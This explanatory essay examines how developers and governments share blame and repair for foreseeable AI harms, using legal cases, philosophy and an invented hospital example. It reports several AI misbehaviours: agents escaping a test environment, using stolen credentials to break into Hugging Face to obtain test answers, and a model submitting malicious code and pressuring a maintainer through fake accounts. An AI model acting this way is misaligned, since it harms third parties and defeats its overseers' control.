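# How developers and governments share responsibility for foreseeable AI harms

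## What does it mean to share responsibility for an AI harm?

Sharing responsibility for an AI harm means dividing the blame, and the cost of putting things right, between the companies that build or run AI systems and the governments that could have prevented or limited the damage. The problem arises when a developer (the company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it) releases a system without enough care, and a government that could have regulated the system, warned people or prepared for trouble does not. If either had not failed, the harm would have been much smaller or would not have happened.

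Each party can then blame the other. The company can say it broke no rule because none existed, and the officials can say they did not build the system. Both may be right. People have had the same argument over contaminated land, unsafe buildings and epidemics, and many of the rules lawyers now use in AI cases are older than computers.

The question became a public dispute in the United States in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He then refused the companies a "liability shield" (a law that limits or removes a company's duty to pay for harm it causes), while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking governments to get involved in safety, as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy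 humanity* (2026).

### Cause, blame, liability and repair

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which causes much of the trouble. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyzes in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning sane. The courts held him legally responsible for the deaths, and he is morally responsible for them too. Hart sorted these uses into role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility, and divided the last into legal and moral liability.

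Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing that writers slid from one sense of "responsibility" to another, and complains that many philosophers kept doing so. Politicians do it too. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pringle reported that Bessent called this the "responsibility of the OpenAI management". That could mean that the managers' decisions led to the break-in, that the managers behaved badly, that a court could make the company pay, or that the company ought to clean up.

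Dividing responsibility for an AI harm requires separate answers to four questions about each party. Did it cause the harm? Was it to blame, in the sense that it acted wrongly? Does the law make it pay? And does it have a duty to put the harm right, whatever a court would order? Philosophers call this duty remedial responsibility. Hart's capacity sense can be left out, since courts and voters ordinarily treat companies and ministries as able to answer for themselves. His role sense doesn't need a separate question, but it helps answer the one about blame, because a ministry's inaction is usually blameworthy due to the duties of its office.

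Lawyers in the English-speaking world mostly test for causation by asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's conduct. Two parties can both meet this test for the same loss. When each party's failure was necessary and only the two together were enough to cause the loss, courts commonly hold each party fully liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. So causation does not naturally divide into shares that add up to a whole, although some rules weigh the strength of a causal connection when they apportion a loss.

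A party can owe money for a harm it caused without being to blame. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth as the wind reached fifty miles an hour, and no tug would tow it away. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each line as it parted, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) found that the crew had shown good judgment and that the storm was more violent than anyone might reasonably have anticipated. The court still upheld an award of $500 to the dock's owners, because the crew had deliberately held the ship to the dock to save it, and this had damaged the dock. The judges added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the ship had been disabled and drifted into the dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that a careful master is not at fault and that whoever builds a dock and contracts to moor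 ships there takes the risk of storms.

A party can also be clearly at fault without having caused the harm. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, hospital staff negligently sent home a night watchman with arsenic poisoning, and he died. His widow lost her case because the judge was satisfied that he would have died even if the hospital had admitted him, since nobody could have given him the antidote in time, according to the Law Gazette's summary. The case is directly relevant to governments that fail to prepare. A ministry that ignores a warning about a weak defence deserves criticism regardless, but it has not added to the loss if the attack would have got through the repaired defence just as easily. Anyone who wants the ministry to pay has to show what the preparation would have achieved.

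A party may be to blame for a harm, and have caused it, without being legally liable. On 16 April 1947 a ship loading ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire at Texas City, Texas. Two ships exploded, killing many people and levelling much of the city. Factories had made the fertiliser to the US government's specifications under an export programme, and a trial judge found that the government's negligence had caused the disaster. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that, even if the judge had the facts right, the victims could not recover damages. A state can ordinarily be sued only if it has consented, and the federal statute that gave consent excluded claims based on officials' discretionary decisions.

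The victims eventually got money through legislation. In *Public Law 378* (1955), the US Congress assumed "the compassionate responsibility of the United States" for the losses and had the Treasury pay them. The Secretary of the Army had to decide whether a loss resulted from the explosions and fires, how much to pay, and to whom, but not whether anyone was at fault. This is remedial responsibility without legal liability, and the statute also shows how limited it can be. The money came eight years after the explosions, was capped at $25,000 per claim, and generally went only to people who had already sued by April 1950. Anyone who accepted a payment gave up all further claims against the government.

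If a party can have a duty to repair harm without being to blame for it, that duty must be able to rest on something else. *Distributing states duties* (Collins, 2016) lists the grounds that philosophers have proposed for a duty to help. A party may owe help because it contributed to someone's plight, is to blame for it, is especially able to help, benefits from the situation, or belongs to the same community as the sufferer. Several of these grounds can apply to both a rich developer and a national government, and theories of how to divide duties differ over which should count most.

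### The chain from developer to user

Several parties usually handle an AI model before it harms anyone. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work, and there may be more than one. For example, if a software firm builds a developer's model into a program for sorting emergency patients, and a hospital buys the program, both the firm and the hospital are deployers. The nurse who operates the program is the user. The patient is not a developer, deployer or user, and may never learn that a model was involved.

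*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how knowledge is divided among developers, deployers and users. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures, but not how anyone will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs, but they are often smaller than developers and have less technical skill. Users understand their own purposes best, but may know nothing about faults introduced by developers or deployers. Because blame depends largely on what a party knew and could control, each has a partial excuse.

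Outsiders have trouble checking those excuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can handle AI harms, partly because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human oversight, add to the uncertainty.

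Companies and advocacy groups have long disagreed about who should be responsible for AI harms. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, collected views for NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools to businesses, wrote that it is the customer who decides how to use them and knows the risk to the person affected. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, wanted laws that make developers, providers and the firms that use AI jointly culpable. The companies' positions match their interests, but that does not make them wrong, and the 2026 paper makes much the same point as Salesforce about who knows the risk. The agency left the question to courts, agencies and legislatures.

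*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reports that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. The law settles how to split a loss between companies in the chain, but leaves open what to do when a public authority's failure has made the loss worse.

Surveyed experts considered both developers and governments highly responsible for addressing most AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They rated how responsible each group was for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models on nearly all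 the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most. For members of the public affected by AI, it was 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them, along with users, the most vulnerable.

These ratings are weaker evidence about blame than they might seem. The researchers defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 5 for governments could mean that they ought to take the lead, that they have the means to, or that they help cause the harm. The experts also scored each actor separately instead of dividing responsibility among them, so two actors can both score 5. The survey shows that informed people expect both companies and governments to act, but it does not establish who should pay when neither does.

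### What a government contributes

Courts in the English-speaking world treat harmful acts differently from failures to prevent harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who merely fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable, unless a special status, an undertaking to help, or having created the danger gives them a duty to act. A government's part in an AI harm is easy to overlook because the developer released the model and the government seems only to have failed to stop it. But governments deal with AI in several capacities, and in some of them they are more than bystanders.

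A government decides what developers must do before a release and who may sue whom afterwards, so leaving AI to the courts is itself a policy. Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules as the way to keep AI safe, while experts warned that US law may not cover AI agents that slip out of control. If the experts are right, the government has relied on a remedy that does not cover some of the harms it is meant to deter.

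A government also plans for emergencies. Preparedness means what it does before a harm to prevent it, detect it or limit the damage, such as backing up hospital records or rehearsing for a power cut. This work would be needed even if every developer in the country were careful, because an attack may use a foreign model or no model at all.

Governments also promote and buy AI. A ministry that subsidises a technology or presses public bodies to adopt it has helped expose people to its risks, and one that runs a model in its own benefits office is a deployer like any other. In the Texas City disaster, the government was promoter, rule-maker and emergency service at once. It had ordered the fertiliser programme and set the specifications. The trial judge also faulted the Coast Guard and other agencies for not regulating the storage or loading, and the victims complained about the firefighting.

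Finally, public bodies test and operate models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately keeps test conditions loose, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most severe case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted and concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. Anthropic had trained the model, but a government institute had set the conditions and run it, so the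 state would have played a part in any damage the code caused.

### An invented case: the hospital network

A made-up example with round figures makes it easier to compare ways of dividing a loss. Attackers use an AI model to break into the computers of a public hospital network, and the attack costs the network's patients $100 million. The model's developer had skipped a safeguard that would have cost $5 million. The health ministry had received a written warning about the weakness in the network, ignored it, and put off a repair that would have cost $3 million. The loss depends on both decisions:

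| Developer's safeguard | Ministry's repair | Loss to patients |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Done | None |
| Skipped | Done | $40 million |
| In place | Put off | $20 million |
| Skipped | Put off | $100 million |

The hospital network is not a deployer, since it never used the model. The attackers are the users, and they are the most to blame, but the example sets them aside to focus on the two parties that could have stopped them or limited the damage.

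The developer and the ministry both helped to cause the loss, because better conduct by either would have made it smaller. On the facts given, the ministry is to blame because it had the warning in writing. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it knew or should have known about such attacks when it skipped the safeguard, which the figures don't show. Legal liability could also fall unevenly if the law protects the ministry from suit, as it protected the US government after Texas City. The patients may then have a claim against the developer alone, and the ministry would pay only if legislators chose to make it.

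## When is an AI harm foreseeable, and to whom?

Whether the developer in the hospital example is to blame depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable party, with the knowledge it had or should have had, would have seen that kind of harm as a real risk. Judges developed this test in cases about burning oil and a broken lamp. It is harder to apply to AI because models do things that nobody predicted, and developers and governments know different things about them.

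### The kind of harm

In October 1951, engineers on the ship Wagon Mound carelessly let furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing ships, and two days later it caught fire. The wharf's owners sued the company that had chartered the ship. Under an English decision of 1921, a careless party had to pay for every direct consequence, however unlikely. The Privy Council rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961) and held that a careless party is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The trial judge had found that nobody could have expected the engineers to know that furnace oil could burn on water, so the company owed nothing for the fire. The oil had also clogged the owners' slipways, but the judges held that responsibility for that minor damage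 did not make the company liable for the fire.

A harm can be legally foreseeable even if the way it happens is not. In Edinburgh in November 1958, Post Office workmen on a tea break left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps nearby. Two boys went in to explore, and the younger, aged eight, knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), holding that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that it did not matter that these were worse than expected or happened in a surprising way. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

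A small risk can be foreseeable too. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case with different evidence, and this time the trial judge found that the officers of the ship that spilled the oil would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The owners of the damaged ships won in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*. The judges reasoned that a careful person may neglect a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have saved money.

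American courts often express this weighing as a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). A party is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution it did not take, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

The two Sydney cases had different outcomes partly because the wharf's owners had a reason not to prove that the fire was foreseeable. Their manager had stopped the welding when he saw the oil, then resumed it after others assured him that it was safe. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, perhaps he should have too, and contributory negligence (the claimant's own carelessness) was then a complete defence in New South Wales. A government that sues a developer could face the same problem, because the evidence that the developer should have foreseen an attack may include reports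 that the government also read.

### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Whether a harm looks foreseeable can depend on how broadly one describes it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models exploited an unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the company's systems. Probably no one predicted that sequence. But the harm sounds much more foreseeable when described generally, as an agent skilled at hacking that might break out of a hacking test and enter someone else's computers.

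Legal scholars disagree about which description of a harm courts should use when judging whether it was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports the view that alignment failures, in which a system does not do what its makers intended, are foreseeable as a class even when no particular failure is. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues against this view on the grounds that an agent can act in new ways of its own. The law can usually assign responsibility when the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms, but such an agent weakens both the user's control and the developer's foresight.

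Some surprising AI failures may be more predictable than they seem. Lawyers punished by courts for filing AI-invented material have said in their defense that the system was a black box. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that such fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk if it follows in a calculable way from a model's design and input. On that view, the lawyer who signs the filing is responsible first, and a claim against the vendor may become possible later.

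*Hughes* supports the broader description. If courts do not require anyone to foresee how a lamp will explode, they have little reason to require a developer to foresee which flaw an agent will exploit. But under the Wagon Mound cases, the kind of harm cannot be as broad as "the model might do something bad". Even if a developer should have expected its chatbot to give wrong medical advice, that does not make a break-in foreseeable, just as the risk of fouled slipways did not make the fire foreseeable. A sensible description would name the injury and the source of the danger, such as theft of data by an agent trained to find security holes.

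*Acting with AI* argues that general foreseeability can show that someone owed a duty of care but cannot show how to split the fault among several parties. A class of harm that is common knowledge is foreseeable to the developer, the ministry and perhaps the user, so a court dividing fault among them has to look at what each one knew.

### Unequal knowledge

Ordinary users know the least. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people judge AI systems by their experience of other people, and so cannot reliably anticipate behaviour that differs from a human's. The makers could learn much more by testing, but they have little incentive to do so. Rane points to litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the jury was not convinced by the company's argument that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests,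 however, that users will be easier to hold negligent as the dangers of AI agents become more widely known.

Developers hold most of the detailed evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to governments, including plans for training runs, safety test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses. The paper describes an "information deficit" between industry and government, and gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models.

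Governments receive only part of this evidence. Developers publish reports on their models but choose most of what goes into them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives every government a survey of the general risks. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, provides for incident reports to the state's emergency office. These reports can put officials on notice of a kind of failure, but only after it has happened, and they go to only one state.

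Governments also can't tell from disclosure whether a company's precautions are good enough. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares a proposed federal law with existing state laws on this point. Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while auditors under the federal bill would judge whether the company's measures are adequate. A government that received the federal kind of audit would find it much harder to claim it didn't know whether those measures were adequate.

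Officials don't depend wholly on what companies tell them. Nolan reports that the US government delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after officials determined that it had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. Developers also don't always know first. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

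The hospital example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose the table shows the losses if attackers try to break in. Under Hand's formula, if the developer reasonably believes that the ministry has done its repair, the developer's $5 million safeguard prevents a $40 million loss and is worth its cost when the chance of an attack is above 12.5%. If the developer knows that the ministry has put off the repair, the safeguard prevents an $80 million loss and the threshold falls to 6.25%. The threshold for the ministry's $3 million repair is 15% if the developer's safeguard is in place and 5% if it is missing.

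With a 10% chance of attack, a party is careless if it knows about the other's failure, but not if it reasonably trusts the other. If both do, the patients could lose $100 million with nobody at fault. In practice, the ministry would struggle to justify its trust in the developer, because attackers can choose a different model. The developer would have to explain why it assumed that hospitals maintain their computers properly.

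Developers and governments cannot escape blame by choosing not to find out about a risk, because the test of foreseeability includes what they should have known. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though the industry formally complied with the rules. They warn that secretive AI laboratories could repeat this pattern. A ministry that never asks for test results could also repeat it.

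### Warnings and notice

A warning gives a government notice when it reaches someone with the power to act and identifies a kind of harm clearly enough that a reasonable official would do something about it. The health ministry in the example had notice because it was warned about a particular weakness that it could repair. Most warnings about AI are much less specific.

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by which time it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development,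 but did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that failing to plan for a slowdown "would be negligent".

Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development. A week after the statement appeared, Gottheimer (2026) cited it and the July break-outs in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, which called for mandatory rules. Gottheimer is one member of Congress and cannot regulate anyone alone, but it would be hard for the US government to claim later that it had not been warned.

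The statement will be strong evidence that the government had notice if it someday needs to slow AI development and has no means of doing so, but it would be weak evidence that officials should have protected a particular hospital. Governments also have to choose among warnings. CMS (2026) reported that, in the same month, over 200 economists, AI researchers and executives told governments to prepare for an economic transformation. Kolt, in an article on "algorithmic black swans", argues that policymakers must prepare for extreme AI risks even though these are hard to predict, and points to COVID-19 as proof that overlooking such events is harmful. That is a reason to make general preparations, such as backups and emergency plans, that don't depend on knowing which warning will come true.

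The companies' position is more awkward because they kept releasing models. In September 2026, around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported his remark and also reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of the Hugging Face break-in.

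A company that issues a warning like this admits that it knew of the risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards they knew or could have known about. A company that warns and then releases without an affordable safeguard is therefore more to blame than one that had no reason to suspect the danger. Its warning counts in its favour only if it helps someone else prevent the harm. A general public statement that AI is dangerous probably would not do that, but telling a ministry about a model's new hacking skills a month before release might.

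The companies' best defence is competition. According to the statement, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and a lone pause might achieve little if rivals carried on. thezvi quotes a reply from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, who said that if experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The defence has some force against the charge of not pausing, but almost none against the charge of skipping a $5 million safeguard. American courts also refuse to treat common practice as a complete excuse. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although most tugs had none.

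Even state legislators who want tougher rules put much of the burden on companies. In Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called the recent incidents a "warning shot". They conceded that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, and wrote that the laboratories had the expertise and "the moral responsibility" to respond. This is a fair account of who can act fastest, but officials who say they see a danger coming can no longer claim to be surprised by it.

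If warnings only increased a company's blame, companies would stop testing and warning. To avoid this, Rane proposes presuming that AI behaviour is unpredictable and letting developers rebut the presumption by publishing full analyses of how their models behave and having independent parties test them. Developers would then be worse off staying silent than being open about their models.

### Hindsight

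Courts and inquiries judge foreseeability after the harm has happened, when it is hard to imagine not knowing the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much this matters with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so students were told to favour hiring the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

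One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any decision. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The city's Disaster Preparedness Commission had warned that ice or debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood, but the river had not risen as high as the bridge in 60 years.

| What the students knew | Judged that the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
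|---|---|
| No flood yet | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Flood had happened | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Flood had happened, and the judge warned them about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Of the 51 students who knew about the flood, 29 (56.9%) found the city responsible, and the judge's warning made no significant difference. The sample was small, and the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a real jury would. The researchers also left out the usual instruction that the claimant must prove the case, which may have exaggerated the gap.

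Later studies found similar results. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczen (2022) ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants and found that a harmful outcome made people rate the harm as more probable, and therefore the person responsible as more negligent. A 2016 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found hindsight bias in professional judges too. Official inquiries are probably also prone to it, since *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that safety experts have often complained of the same bias in accident investigations.

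The people who knew about the flood may still have been right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the planning group was the biased one. An outcome can also be evidence about the earlier risk, as *Hindsight Evidence* argues. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5% or 15%, an average of 10%. A flood in the first winter should raise the juror's estimate to 12.5%, because a flood is three times as likely if the higher figure is right. But the city did not have that evidence when it made its decision, so the juror can use it only to question whether the city had studied the river properly.

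The defendant in the experiment was a public body that had gone against its own experts' advice, so the result applies to ministries as directly as to companies. Among the students who knew about the flood, those who cleared the city put the yearly chance of a flood at about 6.5% on average, while those who found the city responsible put it at nearly 18%. A shift of this size in the estimated chance of an attack could also change the verdict in the hospital example, so that a developer's trust in the ministry is judged negligent rather than reasonable, or the reverse.

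Telling people to beware of hindsight did not help, so anyone judging an AI harm needs evidence from before it happened. This includes the developer's risk estimates at release, the ministry's reasons for delaying a repair, and the warnings about harms that did not happen. Those warnings matter because a ministry that ignored the only warning it received is more to blame than one that acted on the 50 most serious and missed the 51st.

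## On what principles can blame and repair be divided?

If an inquiry finds that the developer and the health ministry should both have foreseen the attack on the hospitals, it still has to decide how much blame each deserves and how much each should pay. Philosophers have developed several principles for such cases, mostly in debates about bureaucracies, poor countries and sweatshops, and economists have added ways to calculate each party's financial share.

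### Blame inside a ministry or a company

The ministry consists of many people. One official received the warning, another drew up the repair schedule, and a minister approved the budget. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

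Thompson wanted to judge each official personally, by asking whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. A minister may have had no way of knowing about a weakness in one computer network, and blaming the whole organisation treats the official who passed on the warning like the one who ignored it. According to *Restoring Responsibility*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Thompson's later essays, the standard is what an average official could have accomplished in the same circumstances. The people who designed the institution bear the most responsibility, but junior officials bear some. The same method works for a developer's engineers and executives, and it stops them from avoiding responsibility by blaming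 one another.

Sometimes nobody meets both of Thompson's conditions. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void, and distinguish it from fragmented responsibility, in which different people answer for different features of the outcome. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found failings in design, monitoring and safety procedures, and crews had left the doors open before. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because communication within the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants had known about the earlier incidents.

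One reply is to blame whoever should have set up better communication. That would work for the ministry too, since somebody decided how it would handle security warnings. But no official could pay $100 million. Thompson's approach can assign blame within each organisation, but it doesn't settle how the two organisations should split the cost.

When many parties are involved, victims may also get no response from any of them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined who responded after recorded AI harms. When businesses or individuals had deployed another company's language model, nobody responded, although it was clear who was accountable. Responses came only when the deployer was a government body. Government bodies were the deployers in 37% of the incidents where the developer and deployer were both known and were different. About a third of these government cases concerned the police,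 but a small team of database editors submitted many of the police reports, so the sample may overrepresent police cases.

### Who should put the harm right

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the British political theorist David Miller asked who has a special duty to fix a bad situation, beyond any duty that everyone shares. He considered four of the usual grounds for such a duty: causation, moral responsibility, ability to help and shared community.

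Each ground fails in some cases if used alone. A party may cause a harm through no fault of its own, and a guilty party may be bankrupt. If the most capable party always has to help, others can be careless and leave the repair to it. Community ties explain why a government owes something to its own citizens, but not why a foreign developer owes them anything. Miller therefore proposed a "connection theory", in which any of these links to the victims can create a duty, and stronger links count for more when several parties have them. Miller later added benefiting from the harm as another link. The theory's main attraction is that victims nearly always have someone to turn to.

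In the hospital example, the ministry has all four of the original links. It is linked to the patients by causation and blame, it can pay, and they are its own citizens. The developer has the causal link, can probably pay, and is also to blame if it should have foreseen the attack. The theory therefore gives both a duty to the patients, but it has no formula for weighing the links against each other, so it can't determine how much each owes.

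In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's theory could let a state cause suffering, be morally responsible for it, and still escape the duty to repair it. A developer could likewise escape if a rich government were closer to the victims. Brooks adds that no international mechanism makes the responsible state deliver help, and the patients would have a similar problem if the developer were abroad. It helps to separate the duty to act first from the duty to bear the final cost. The ministry should restore the hospitals at once because it can, and recover the developer's share later, but this works only if someone can make the developer pay.

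Simpler rules assign responsibility using a single link, so there is no need to weigh several against each other. These rules are familiar from arguments over who should pay for climate change. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) again asked how to distribute responsibilities, this time for climate change.

The polluter-pays rule, which many clean-up statutes adopt, makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. The best argument for the rule is that a company that doesn't pay for the damage it does will do too much of it, because its prices will leave out part of the real cost. Applied to AI, the rule makes developers and deployers pay. A state that merely failed to regulate pays nothing, unless failing to stop pollution counts as polluting, so the rule is a poor guide to harms that depend on failures by both a company and the state. It can also be harsh on a polluter that could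 not have known of the danger.

Under the beneficiary-pays rule, those who gain from an activity should pay for the harm it causes, because it is unfair to keep the profit while others bear the losses. A successful developer would owe a lot, and a state would owe something too, since it taxes the profits and may save money by using AI in public services. But gains are a poor measure of the harm done. A careful developer that made a large profit would owe far more than a reckless one that lost money on its model, which would owe nothing.

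A rule based on ability to pay compensates victims with the least hardship for those who pay. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives another reason to consider resources. If liability depended on culpability, the companies that design and operate AI agents could deny blame by pointing to the agents' autonomy. The paper suggests looking instead at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it.

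Dividing repair by ability to pay alone takes no account of conduct, so a careless party with few assets would owe little. The state would usually owe the most, because it can tax and borrow more than almost any company. But the state's money comes from taxpayers, including the hospital patients, who would then pay part of their own compensation.

### Responsibility without blame

Some harms come from the ordinary conduct of so many people that looking for a guilty party misses most of the problem. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses clothing factories as its main example. An American department store might buy from an importer, which orders from a Philippine exporter. The exporter hires a contractor, which divides the work among small factories and people sewing at home. The workers endure long hours, unsafe buildings and wages often below the legal minimum. The factory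 owner blames competition and pressure from the buyers, and the store says it has never employed these workers.

Young called the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, the party whose voluntary action caused a past event is responsible for it, and everyone else is thereby cleared. Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing those processes, even if nobody can trace the harm to a particular action. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. Victims share it too. Garment workers, for example, have the strongest interest in improving their working conditions and know the most about them, though they often need outside support to act.

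The factory owners' excuse resembles that of AI companies that say they cannot slow down alone. Young accepted that such pressure can be real, and described the state as the proper body to relieve it. If the law sets a minimum standard for everyone, a decent employer doesn't have to fear that less scrupulous rivals will undercut it. By this reasoning, governments are responsible for setting a minimum safety standard for all AI developers, and developers are responsible for helping to establish it instead of citing its absence as an excuse.

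Young's practical argument is that people who feel accused try to blame others, and usually can, because others really are involved. Treasury officials and AI executives can keep blaming each other for a long time. They have less reason to be defensive if they are asked to help change the rules.

However, Young's model can make serious wrongdoing look like ordinary participation. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* criticises it for playing down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. Young didn't intend to excuse anyone, and wrote that governments which fail to enforce labour standards deserve blame, although some poor ones face severe constraints. She suggested that those with more power to change things have more responsibility, but otherwise left open how to measure its degrees. The liability model works better for the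 hospital attack, in which two known parties skipped two known precautions. Young's model suits harms without an obvious wrongdoer, such as job losses that follow when thousands of firms lawfully adopt AI.

### Does blaming one party relieve the other?

In 1985 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that a party's responsibility for a harm depends on what it did, what it knew and how freely it acted, and isn't reduced just because someone else also behaved badly. Public arguments about AI often assume instead that there is a fixed amount of blame for each harm, so that the more a company deserves, the less is left for the government.

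A variation on the hospital example supports the argument. If a flood, rather than the ministry's neglect, had left the network just as weak, the patients would have suffered the same loss, and the developer would have made the same choice with the same knowledge. A flood can't take over any of the developer's blame, so there is no reason to think that the ministry does in the original case.

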